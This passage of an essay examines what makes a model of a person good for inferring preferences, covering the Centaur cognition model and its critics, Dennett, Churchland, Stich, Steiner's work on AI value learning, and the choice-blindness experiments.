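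Some of the 46% of employees whom the default moves may be like the pedestrian. They want a pension but have not got round to asking for one, or want the cash but have not got round to refusing the pension. Others may be like Joe at the counter. The two groups' choices look the same under both defaults, but a different question could help to separate them. Suppose the company had no default and made every recruit tick "yes" or "no" before her first day. Recruits with a settled preference would mostly tick the same box however the form was laid out, while those without one might tick whichever box came first. If many did, the company could not base its default on what those recruits prefer, and would have to use something else, such as how much money they are likely to need in retirement.

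## What makes a model good besides accurate prediction

A company that only wanted to forecast how many recruits would tick "yes" wouldn't need to know which of them had a settled preference. It could fit a formula to earlier recruits' answers, with terms for age, pay and the order of the boxes but none for wanting a pension. According to the first half of premise 5, such a formula isn't a good model for inferring preferences, however accurate it is. The LessWrong commenter who wrote the five premises said that a good model also needs whatever makes it a good idea to talk about preferences, but didn't explain what that is.

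### What happens when prediction comes first

In 2021 the psychologist Joshua Peterson and his colleagues published what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They fitted neural networks to people's choices, first requiring each network to take the form of a classical theory, such as expected utility, and then loosening the requirements step by step. With this much data, the least constrained networks predicted best. In these networks the value of one gamble can depend on everything about the other, so they need not include a fixed scale for how much a person values money. The researchers then used the networks' accuracy as a target and found a mixture of simpler theories, with recognisable scales for money and chance, that came close to it.

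In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour in almost every kind of psychology experiment. They made a model called Centaur by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on plain-English transcripts of 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, participants learn by trial and error which trees grow well in two gardens, and Centaur predicts whether each participant will plant the next tree.

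The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a participant made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.44), or about 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56 (57%), and the original Llama scored 0.58 (56%). Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment, and it predicted choices well in several kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data.

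Critics doubt that this success explains anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become more available as time passes, but Centaur's training method could fit data like that as easily as real data. Binz and colleagues had checked that Centaur predicts non-human behaviour poorly. In a test based on economic games, it predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time and an artificial agent's only 35% of the time. That is evidence that the trained model is specific to people, but that specificity came from its data. Orr and colleagues object that nothing in Centaur's design rules out impossible results like the memory example.

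Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times in their tests differed considerably from people's.

Other researchers asked which information Centaur relies on. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) traces much of Centaur's advantage to links between a participant's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four experiments that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted participants'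 choices better than the psychologists' models in all four. When they left only the letters that participants had pressed, Centaur still did better in two.

The order to press J is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcript still included the participant's real choices. Those didn't follow the order, so a good forecaster would soon have ignored it too. Centaur's predictions also got worse in every condition, which suggests that it had used the instructions to some extent. The result with the bare letters is harder to dismiss, because in those two experiments Centaur could outdo the specialists' models with no information about the participants' goals.

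In a follow-up, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of the experiments but no training on people's choices in it. These models fit people's behaviour comparably to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a system works as people do because its behaviour matches theirs.

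One answer is that Centaur doesn't have to work as people do. Musslick (2025) compares simulators of participants with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. This is a good defence of Centaur as a way to try out an experiment before recruiting anybody. Binz and colleagues also used it to improve a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated 1 or 0. A language model suggested that participants count the 1s and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. That rule fitted the choices much less well than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

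The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In these, participants had picked the product with fewer 1s because a better expert liked it. Suppose the experts, from best to worst, rate product A at 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B at 0, 1, 1, 1. Counting the 1s gives A 2 and B 3. Favouring the best experts, by weighting the ratings 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, gives A 1.125 and B 0.875. Someone who combines the two totals, with a weight of 0.1 on the count and 0.9 on the weighted total, values A at 1.21 and B at 1.09, and chooses A. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two totals, and its score was 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

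The improved theory includes something a participant might mean by "I care more about what the best expert thinks". Centaur may have learned this too, but nobody has yet identified a part of Centaur that represents how much a participant cares about anything.

### Five candidates

Better prediction alone wouldn't supply what is missing, since Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy clerks all behave alike. Anyone who thinks that one of these accounts of the clerk is better than the others must therefore have some other standard in mind. That is enough to support the first half of premise 5, but it doesn't identify the standard. There are at least five candidates:

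- The model has a part that we can pick out as the person's preferences, separate from her beliefs and abilities.
- It describes people and what they want, rather than things much smaller or larger than a person.
- It is simple for what it explains.
- Its parts correspond to causes of behaviour.
- The person could recognise or endorse the preferences that the model gives her.

A requirement is redundant if every model that meets the others also meets it. We can test each requirement by looking for a model that meets all the others and still goes wrong.

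### A separate part for preferences

Suppose the clerk has learned by trial and error when to leave the office. She has a single score for each action, which rises when the action turns out well and falls when it turns out badly. She once got a cold look for leaving first, so leaving has a low score and she stays. Psychologists call this model-free learning, and some participants in the experiments behind Centaur seem to have chosen this way.

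A model made up of these scores is simple and describes a person. The scores cause what she does, and she would agree that she is reluctant to leave. But the model contains only the combined effect of how much she minds a penalty and how sure she is that there will be one, so her friend can't learn from it which of the two makes her reluctant.

If the clerk works like this, the model is correct, and there may be no separate fact about how much she minds. The requirement of a separate part therefore tests whether anybody can use the model to talk about preferences, not whether the model is true.

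It also counts against the greedy clerk, who values exactly what she chooses. News about penalties therefore changes her values as well as her actions. The model lists her beliefs separately, but what it calls her "values" also includes them.

### People and what they want

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes how people usually predict one another. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional stance. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts what will happen from the laws of physics.

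The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict a day on Wall Street particle by particle, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything. His objection was that our wants might then exist only from the point of view of less clever observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Nothing in their physics groups these movements together as ways of ordering the shares. Dennett also imagines an Earthling who hears one side of a phone call, in which a woman learns that the boss is coming to dinner and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts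 that a car with two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, each collision the driver will avoid on the way.

Adding detail about how wants turn into actions may improve a model's predictions, but observers can lose the ability to identify the person's desires in it long before they are modelling particles. Da Pelo and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's remark that a model with every possible restriction would reproduce a whole human being. Such a copy of the clerk would predict her actions perfectly, but her friend would still have to work out what she wants. A model can also have too little detail. If it takes people's wants directly from a questionnaire, it can't account for people who unknowingly use a scale of 1 to 10 inconsistently.

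The Martians' physics has no separate part for preferences either, so it doesn't test the second requirement in isolation. A better test is a model that divides the clerk into a worrier and a homebody, each with its own beliefs and wants, who negotiate when to leave. The model could be simple, its parts could correspond to causes, and the clerk might agree that part of her wants to go home. But the wants in the model belong to the parts rather than to the clerk, so getting her preferences from it requires a further rule for combining them.

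### Simple for what it explains

An observer can also attribute too many wants to a person. If the clerk goes home early one wet Tuesday, the observer could add that she dislikes the office on wet Tuesdays, and do the same for every other exception. Dennett illustrates the problem with a lectern, which one could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

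Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Recording 200 of the clerk's evenings as 1 for "stayed" or 0 for "left early" takes 200 binary digits. If she left early on ten of them, an observer could instead write "she stays, except on these evenings" and list the numbers of those evenings. Each number takes 8 digits, so the exceptions take 80. The rule takes another 20, for a total of 100, half the length of the original list. With 25 exceptions, the numbers alone would take 200 digits, and this description would save nothing.

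The same calculation can show whether another want is worth adding. Suppose six of the ten exceptions were evenings when the clerk's sister visited, and the observer already knows the dates of her visits. Listing the six evenings takes 48 digits. Adding "she likes to see her sister" shortens the description if it takes fewer than 48 digits, but adding a separate want for each evening would never shorten it.

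Centaur does badly by this standard. Orr and colleagues count 7,000 adjustable numbers in it for each choice in its data. That count is a little unfair, because Binz and colleagues left Llama's own numbers unchanged and added only 0.15% as many, or about ten for each choice. Still, many theories of choice use only a handful of adjustable numbers in total to cover everybody.

Simplicity is good for removing superfluous wants, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it doesn't rule out the greedy or the indifferent clerk.

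### Parts that correspond to causes

Suppose the clerk goes home early on Thursdays because her manager is away. The radio also broadcasts an opera on Thursdays, and her friend concludes that she leaves to hear it. His model is simple, describes a person, and includes a separate want, and she agrees that she loves opera. Her love of opera is real, but it doesn't affect when she leaves.

The friend would find this out if the broadcasts moved to Fridays. Much of this requirement is therefore already in premise 3, that claims about preferences must hold in counterfactual situations. Philosophers disagree about whether a want has to be a cause in some stronger sense. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs and wants are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, in the structure of the brain.

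Dennett compares this with two ways to produce a picture of black bars. One is to print clean bars and scatter stray dots over them. The other is to start with blurred smudges and repeatedly sharpen the contrast until edges appear. He says that even with good evidence about which process made a picture, it can be rational to ignore the difference and call it a picture of bars. He also thinks wants and beliefs still have causal power on this view. A "Free Lunch" sign will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. He thinks such tests are enough to establish a cause.

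Dennett's weaker standard is enough for a friend who wants to know what would get the clerk to come to dinner. If he changes what she expects of her colleagues and she comes, her expectation made a difference, whatever her brain was doing. If we take preferences to be inner states, he also needs the stronger standard. A clerk who behaves like someone who likes the office only because of a few hundred separate routines meets the weaker standard but may fail the stronger one.

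### Bob's long equation

*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a LessWrong post by Yvain, describes Bob, who says ten years when asked for a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, after forgetting the question, he says five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. He gives the same answers if the process is repeated. Yvain supposes that Bob imagines each crime and picks a sentence that feels about as unpleasant as the crime.

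With enough questions, an observer could find an equation for Bob's answers. It might be five years, plus five if the thief is homeless, plus one if Bob hasn't eaten for six hours, minus one if his team has just won. The equation would predict his answers well, and it could also be fairly short, separate from his other beliefs, and accurate about what causes his answers. But Bob would be horrified to see it. Yvain says Bob would have brain surgery to remove it if he could, and is therefore reluctant to call it a preference.

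Yvain would describe Bob as having several tendencies instead. Some lead him to particular sentences, and others lead him towards fairness, compassion and consistency. When Bob sees his two answers side by side, he will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them. A tendency that survives when he considers it together with the others is in reflective equilibrium, and Yvain thinks this is about as close to a preference as anyone can get.

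Some commenters on the post defended Bob. One said that a million dollars doesn't seem like much in a hedge fund. Another said that people imagine the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager looking at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured a gun, his answers reflect a belief about violence, and he might stand by them. So whether he endorses the preferences in a model depends on how well the model separates them from his beliefs.

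The preferences in a good model should also be ones that the person accepts as things they want, even if they regret some of them. A smoker may wish that she didn't want a cigarette, but she accepts that she wants one, and a friend who concluded otherwise would be wrong. Requiring her to endorse the craving would therefore be too strict. Requiring people only to recognise a preference seems too weak, because Bob recognises his prejudice as soon as he sees the two answers. He would say that there was something wrong with how he had been judging poor thieves, not that he wants them to serve longer.

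People also disown wants that embarrass them. For example, a man might say he prefers classical music but play pop. Yvain suspects that we endorse consistency and fairness partly because doing so is socially useful. A police chief who freed a thief for being a friend, and admitted to not caring much about consistency, would soon lose the job. A person's endorsements, like her other statements, are therefore evidence that needs interpretation.

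The requirement is still hard to do without. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows an account of the clerk in which she dislikes being at home but plans as if she liked it. This account has a separate part for preferences, describes a person, and is about as simple as the sensible account. It can even correspond to the same causes, since nothing in a brain state itself marks it as liking or disliking. The clerk would reject this account, but that counts against it only if we make the normative assumption that she has some authority about what she wants. The first four requirements don't include that assumption.

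### Carnap's standards

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a general procedure for replacing a loose concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves whales out. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether such a replacement was true, only whether it was satisfactory, and he gave four standards for judging this:

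- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though it may differ considerably.
- Exactness: there are clear rules for its use.
- Fruitfulness: it allows people to state many general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three standards permit.

The zoologists' concept differs from the old one more than it had to, but it is more fruitful because the animals it covers have much more in common with each other than all the things that live in the sea do.

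Most of the requirements for a model of a person fall under these criteria. A separate part for preferences makes the concept more exact, because an observer can tell what is a preference and what is a belief. Parts that correspond to causes make it more fruitful. Once the friend knows that the clerk leaves when her manager is away, he can say something about holidays, changes of manager and new jobs. He could say nothing reliable about these if he knew only about the opera broadcasts. The requirement that wants belong to people falls under similarity, because everyone already uses the word that way.

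Endorsement fits Carnap's standards less well, because they concern the people who use a concept, such as zoologists classifying whales, rather than whatever the concept describes. The clerk uses the word "prefer" herself and can object to what others say she prefers. In ordinary life, people usually treat such an objection as a reason to think again. An economist could replace "preference" with a concept that was exact, fruitful and simple but ignored these objections. It might be excellent for studying markets, but it wouldn't be much use for finding out how the clerk would like her friends to treat her.

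### When the requirements conflict

A model that does better on one of these standards may do worse on another. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two people who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones regards as noise, and makes fewer errors. Suppose a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, Jones gains an average of 0.5 per bet and Brown 0.9. But if Jones can place ten bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, he gains 5 in that time while Brown gains 0.9. Jones then earns more with his simpler rule, even if Brown considers his own pattern more real.

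For Bob, accuracy conflicts with endorsement. The equation predicts the sentences he gives before anyone shows him both answers, and his preference for fairness predicts what he says afterwards. A model that predicts both has to include the prejudice, the preference for fairness, and some account of when he notices that they conflict. This model is longer than either simpler one, but it explains more, and the prejudice can appear in it as an influence on Bob's judgement rather than as something he wants.

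A model with a separate part for preferences may also misdescribe what causes a person's choices. If the clerk decides by a single learned score, the model that best describes the causes has no such part, and including one adds a division that doesn't exist in her. The friend then has to choose between an accurate account that doesn't answer his question and a convenient one that gives a made-up answer. It would be more honest to tell him that his question has no exact answer.

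The two most important requirements are a separate part for preferences and a person for them to belong to, because a model that lacks either one doesn't describe what anyone prefers. Simplicity and correspondence to causes are matters of degree, and scientists want both from models of almost anything. Endorsement matters most when somebody means to act on the answer. The experiment on expert ratings is encouraging because a short, understandable rule predicted as well as Centaur. But it had fewer than 100 participants and tested only one kind of choice, and nobody knows how often such a rule exists.

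### Whether preferences depend on the observer's purpose

If the right balance between these standards depends on what a model is for, then perhaps what the clerk prefers depends on that too. The caretaker models her as someone who likes to stay late, while her friend models her as someone who would rather be at home. An advertiser might choose the model that best predicts what she buys when she is tired. If each of them can rightly call the result her real preferences, then "her real preferences" no longer refers to a fact about her.

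Dennett argues in *True Believers* that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is objective. The same applies to the choice of questions. The caretaker can choose to ask about heating and the friend about dinner, but neither decides how the clerk would respond to an invitation. On this view, the caretaker has a true answer to a narrow question, and he is mistaken only if he expects it to answer the friend's question too.

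That deals with observers who ask different questions, but Dennett describes a harder case. Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella, and both predict her well over many years. Each sometimes gets right what the other gets wrong, even on matters of life and death, and their errors have no pattern that would let either of them improve. Dennett concludes that there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice would be up to the observer. Millhouse (2021) tries to make patterns less dependent on observers by asking how hard it is to interpret a system as having one. He argues that a short program can do the interpreting for genuine patterns. This would probably exclude interpretations as strained as the lectern's beliefs, but not one that reverses every preference, because the program for it is hardly any longer than the original.

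The objection is right about some cases, but it doesn't follow that any purpose will do. People talk about preferences in order to predict each other, help each other, strike bargains and divide things fairly, and they expect one answer to serve all of these purposes. When the friend learns that the clerk would rather be at home, he can guess when she will leave, and he also has a reason to offer her a lift. The advertiser's model may predict her shopping better than the friend could, but if she would be dismayed to see it, it gives nobody a reason to bring her more of what she buys when she is tired. The advertiser can still call what he has found her preferences, but he can't then justify his advertisements by saying that he is only giving her what she wants.

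## How far a model may depart from the everyday picture of people

Premise 5 ends with the tentative suggestion that a good model of a person should also resemble the intuitive picture of people. The worry is that scientists could improve a model while the part they call "preferences" gradually comes to mean something else. Giving people what they "prefer" in this new sense might then do them no good.

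Suppose researchers can predict the clerk's day better if they score each activity by how quickly she goes back to it after an interruption. They call this score the strength of her preference. Biting her nails scores highest, well above seeing her sister. The score improves their predictions, but a friend who used it to plan her birthday would choose the wrong activity.

Nobody would make that mistake with nail-biting, because everyone knows about bad habits. It would be easier to make with a variable that has no everyday name. But a model that never departs from the everyday picture keeps whatever errors that picture contains, and there may be many.

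### Why better prediction may not lead back to wants

In 2019 Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn what people value, described how the meaning could change even if the science is correct. Suppose you want to eat a strawberry, and a programmer wants an AI system to learn this. The programmer might train the system to model the world as accurately as it can, then add a rule that treats you as a special object with desires. But "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the everyday picture as much as "want" does. The system's most accurate description of the world may contain only molecules, in which case the rule would add your desires to a model that has no strawberry for you to want.

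Steiner connects this with the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, which are the things an object lets someone do. A door affords opening and locking, and an experienced thief may see more possibilities in it. People similarly think of strawberries as things to pick and eat. To understand your wish, the system needs a human way of describing both you and everything else the wish involves.

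Training a model for accuracy won't make it describe people in terms of beliefs and desires, because a description in terms of molecules is more accurate. The programmer could instead reward good predictions that take little computation, since people may talk about wants partly to save effort. Steiner doubts that this would be enough. The psychological models that people use have changed over history, so more than one must be efficient enough to live by. The system might find yet another and end up with "an inhuman model of humans", so it also needs information from people about how they see each other. Even then, it has to include enough detail to capture what matters without including so much that it no longer describes people in terms of beliefs and desires.

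If you reach for a strawberry, a model that records only that you reached for red fruit can't distinguish wanting to eat it from wanting to paint it. A model that tracks how your nerves respond to the sugar might predict every swallow, but it might also rate stimulating those nerves with an electrode as highly as eating the strawberry.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner says human values appear only in a narrow zone, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A commenter objected that he wants his body to stay healthy, which is biology, and wants a large population to live happy lives, which is statistics. Steiner replied that the claim is about the terms in which people describe what they want. Someone who wants to stay healthy doesn't specify what each organ should be doing. With today's medicine, keeping her healthy may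 be nearly the same as keeping her organs as they are. With better technology, someone who wanted health might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep her organs would refuse.

The commenter also pointed out that different brains encode the world differently, yet travellers manage to learn what foreigners value. Steiner answered that travellers do this by learning the foreigners' concepts, and would do much worse with only a snippet of their behaviour and no chance to talk. The commenter then suggested that a system could list every reasonable way of extending what it had learned, find the cases where these differ, such as cyborgs, and ask people about them. That would supply some of the missing information, but Steiner thinks people often give bad answers about remote situations, sometimes to protect their self-image.

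Language models have since learned to use words like "want" much as people do, mostly by predicting text, so training for prediction doesn't always lead away from the everyday picture. Steiner makes only the weaker claim that nothing in the training guarantees a human way of seeing people, and that the pressure towards lower-level descriptions grows as a system gets more resources. Centaur fits this claim, since it predicts choices very well even though no one has identified any part of it as representing a participant's wants.

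### Whether folk psychology is a failed theory

Steiner wants AI systems to copy the everyday picture of people because it is the one people use. Eliminative materialists think the picture is deeply wrong and that some or all of the mental states in it don't exist. The best-known statement of their case is Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981).

Paul Churchland argues that folk psychology is a theory with laws, such as the law that anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be. This law relates what a person fears to what she wants, much as a law of physics relates numbers such as mass and force. Like any other theory, folk psychology could be false, and Churchland gives three reasons to suspect that it is. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved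 since the ancient Greeks, and its scope has shrunk, since people no longer use it to explain the anger of the wind and the generosity of rivers. It also has no clear connection with neuroscience or the rest of physical science.

Churchland imagines a future theory that describes brain states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, like a shadow. "I'd rather be at home" would still carry some information about the clerk, but the laws of her behaviour would be stated in terms of the shapes. There would be no preferences, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

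Most of Churchland's examples don't count against preferences in particular. Preferences were never meant to explain how a fielder makes a running catch, and a theory of what people want can be right without explaining sleep. The notion of preference has also developed over time. Economists turned it into models that forecast the use of a railway before anyone had ridden it, and that generalized to new lotteries better than methods without a notion of preference. Those models still make large errors, but they differ greatly from the psychology of Sophocles' time. Bogdan (2015) rejects Churchland's starting point, arguing that common-sense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of the mind. That would explain why it ignores sleep, but a social practice can still rest on false assumptions.

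Premise 2 relies on functional definitions, and Churchland has a better argument against them. Some alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits in them, one of which they called mercury. A stubborn alchemist faced with modern chemistry could have said that "ensouled by mercury" only meant being in a state that makes a substance shine, melt when heated, and combine with other substances in that state. Metals do all this, so alchemy would have been right. If this defence can save alchemy, it can save any theory, including one that explains what people do by their preferences.

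A functional definition can't save every everyday term, because it requires a single state that fills most of the role it describes. Suppose a clerk goes home as soon as the danger of a penalty has passed, says that she would rather be at home, and plans her holidays there. If one state causes all three, it is a good candidate for a preference. If they come from three unrelated mechanisms, "preference" seems more like the alchemists' "mercury", a term that names nothing real. Lewis accepted that a theory can be false enough for this to happen to its terms. Experiments can help show whether folk psychology is such a theory.

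### Changing the subject

*A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007) summarises the philosopher Frank Jackson's argument that anyone who gives up too many of the platitudes about a thing is no longer talking about that thing. Suppose a neuroscientist claims that preferences do exist, and that they are the solid shapes. If the shapes don't respond to what people learn, don't help to explain what they choose, and have nothing to do with what pleases or disappoints them, the neuroscientist is using the word "preferences" for something else.

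Jackson thinks folk theory can be corrected, writing that there is "nothing sacrosanct" about it. He allows, for example, that people might replace the ordinary idea of free action with one similar enough to serve the same purpose. The summary's objection is that this isn't really a correction, because it introduces a new word that sounds like the old one. The difference matters for promises about preferences. If the friend promised to respect the clerk's preferences, he can't keep his word by respecting something else called "preferences", however useful that is to science.

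Jackson also compares studying a concept to reading a wanted poster before going after the fugitive. The poster can lead to the right man even if it has the colour of his eyes wrong. This suggests a fairly relaxed standard, under which the everyday picture can guide the search for someone's preferences without being accurate in every detail. But the comparison doesn't establish how many details can be wrong.

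Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, doubts that there is an answer. He once sympathized with eliminative materialism, but came to think that its supporters had skipped a step. Even if folk psychology says many false things about beliefs and desires, they may still exist, since people have been wrong about plenty of things that exist. To get from "the theory is false" to "there are no such things", one needs a theory of reference, an account of how words come to stand for things.

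If folk psychology turns out to be badly wrong, a description theory implies that "preference" may stand for nothing, because the word stands for whatever fits most of what folk psychology says about preferences, and nothing may fit. On a causal-historical theory, the word stands for whatever is suitably linked to the history of its use, even if the people using it were wrong about what that thing is like. William Lycan favours the causal-historical theory and is willing to give up much of common sense about belief and desire while still saying that both exist. Stich points out that the same reasoning might let us say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen.

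Stich suggests a way to test one's intuitions, which we can try on preferences. We first drop the assumption that people always know what they prefer. We then drop, in turn, the assumptions that their preferences are consistent, that learning new facts affects how they act on those preferences, and that getting what they prefer usually pleases them. Most people would say that the word "preference" still applies after the first change, but few would be sure after the last. According to Stich, most people who try this with a theory they believe lose any clear intuition once the theory has become bad enough. He concludes that in such cases there is probably no fact about whether the word refers to anything.

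Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, find another gap in both sides' arguments. Each side needs the principle that something is a preference if and only if the word "preference" refers to it, and neither has shown that this principle holds under its own account of reference. The principle seems obvious, and it is true of reference, whatever reference turns out to be, but the two sides' accounts differ and it can hold under at most one of them.

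Stich also thinks that the answer wouldn't matter much, because our ordinary notion of reference is only one of many ways to link words to things. That seems right if the question is only whether preferences exist, but less so if somebody intends to give people what they prefer, because some of those links would make "preferences" refer to things people care about and others would make it refer to nail-biting. So it is more useful to ask which platitudes a new model gives up, and whether someone who relied on the model could still do the clerk a favour.

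### Reasons for choices that people never made

Psychologists have tested the platitude that people know why they choose what they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often tell more than they can know about the causes of their own behaviour. Johansson, Hall and colleagues observe in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) that classic studies of this kind found the mismatch between stated reasons and actual causes in the answers of groups. If most customers in a cafeteria take whichever dessert is at the front, and none of them mentions its position, some must be wrong about their reasons, but any particular customer may simply have wanted that dessert.

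Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes they then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those with unlimited time to choose and less similar pairs noticed no more than 27%. Including everything participants reported afterwards brought the total for all groups to at most 26%. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the follow-up interviews confirmed that the effect was real and that participants weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on.

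Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining their real ones. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they hadn't chosen. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde might say he liked the woman's dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

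The same group later offered people two samples of jam or tea, asked which they liked better, and secretly switched the two before people tried their favourite again. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

The clerk would certainly notice if someone swapped her flat for her office, whereas the participants were choosing between strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and may have had only slight preferences. But the experiments still count against the idea that people should be able to recognise the preferences in a good model, because participants sincerely recognised, and even explained, preferences opposite to those they had just shown. If a friend tells the clerk "you obviously love it here" and she thoughtfully answers "yes, I suppose it's the quiet", the friend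 has learned very little about whether she does.

The choice blindness results also bear on whether a single state both guides a person's choice and shapes what they say about it. Whatever led a participant to point at one face evidently didn't control what he said about his choice a moment later. Johansson and colleagues conclude that scientists shouldn't tie their concept of intention too closely to common sense. Yet the *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) calls people's reports about their choices an indispensable foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences. A modest revision of the everyday picture can accommodate both points by treating people's reports as evidence of what they want, but as weaker evidence when the preference is slight, the question comes after the choice, and the answer is an explanation.

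### Whose everyday picture

If a model should stay close to the everyday picture of people, it matters whether everyone shares the same picture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Miller traced the difference to contrasting ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in knowledge or reasoning ability. Observers with different ideas of a person might explain the clerk's late evenings by her anxious character and try to reassure her, or by the demands of her position and speak to her manager.

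Ideas about rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Nisbett and others on differences between cultures, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles like the ones over which Savage corrected himself. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. So even a single person may have more than one intuitive picture, depending on which arguments she has just heard.

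It is less clear how much the picture has changed over time. Steiner uses historical change as evidence that there are many workable ways of seeing people, while Churchland complains that our everyday psychology is essentially that of the Greeks. They may each be right about different parts of the picture. People no longer think rivers are generous, and they now have ideas such as unconscious motives, but a modern audience can still follow what Antigone wants and why Creon won't let her have it.

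Observers also rely on their own minds when they interpret others. Stich argues that everyday descriptions of what people believe are vague and depend on the observer, partly because other people's beliefs are easier to describe the more they resemble our own. If the same is true of wants, the everyday picture will be least reliable for people least like the observer.

Groups differ mainly in which wants they find intelligible, what they count as a mistake, and how far they blame the person or the situation. None of this shows that any group manages without the idea of wanting. A model can therefore stay close to what the everyday pictures of people have in common, but only if someone checks that what seems common isn't just the local picture.

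### What agreement about other people proves

Despite these differences, people agree a great deal about each other. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong points out that almost everyone would accept that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, or that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He explains that evolution gave people the same mental machinery for interpreting others, which they largely use on themselves as well. He suggests turning this into the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those preferences really are.

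But people may agree because they are right or because they all make the same assumptions. Suppose each of five colleagues has a 70% chance of being right about whether the clerk would rather be at home or at the office, and both answers seem equally likely before anyone asks them. All five say "home". If their mistakes are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If they all use the same method on the same evidence, so that they are right or wrong together, five opinions are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

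If Armstrong is right about the shared machinery, the colleagues are closer to the second case, and the machinery has sometimes led people badly wrong. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong notes that people applied it to the weather and came to believe in gods. "Thor is angry" seemed a simple explanation of thunder to people with a built-in talent for recognising anger, though it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. People can also share blind spots about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many common biases only recently, so people must have agreed about each other for a very long time without noticing those biases.

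The clerk's colleagues are people too, so the mental machinery they use to understand people resembles whatever produces her behaviour. This gives them some reason to trust it about her. They don't have this reason to trust it about thunder, because it resembles nothing in a storm. It also works less well for someone whose mind differs from theirs. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* added that a non-human observer might not know whether an angry man was joking, acting in a play or about to kill someone.

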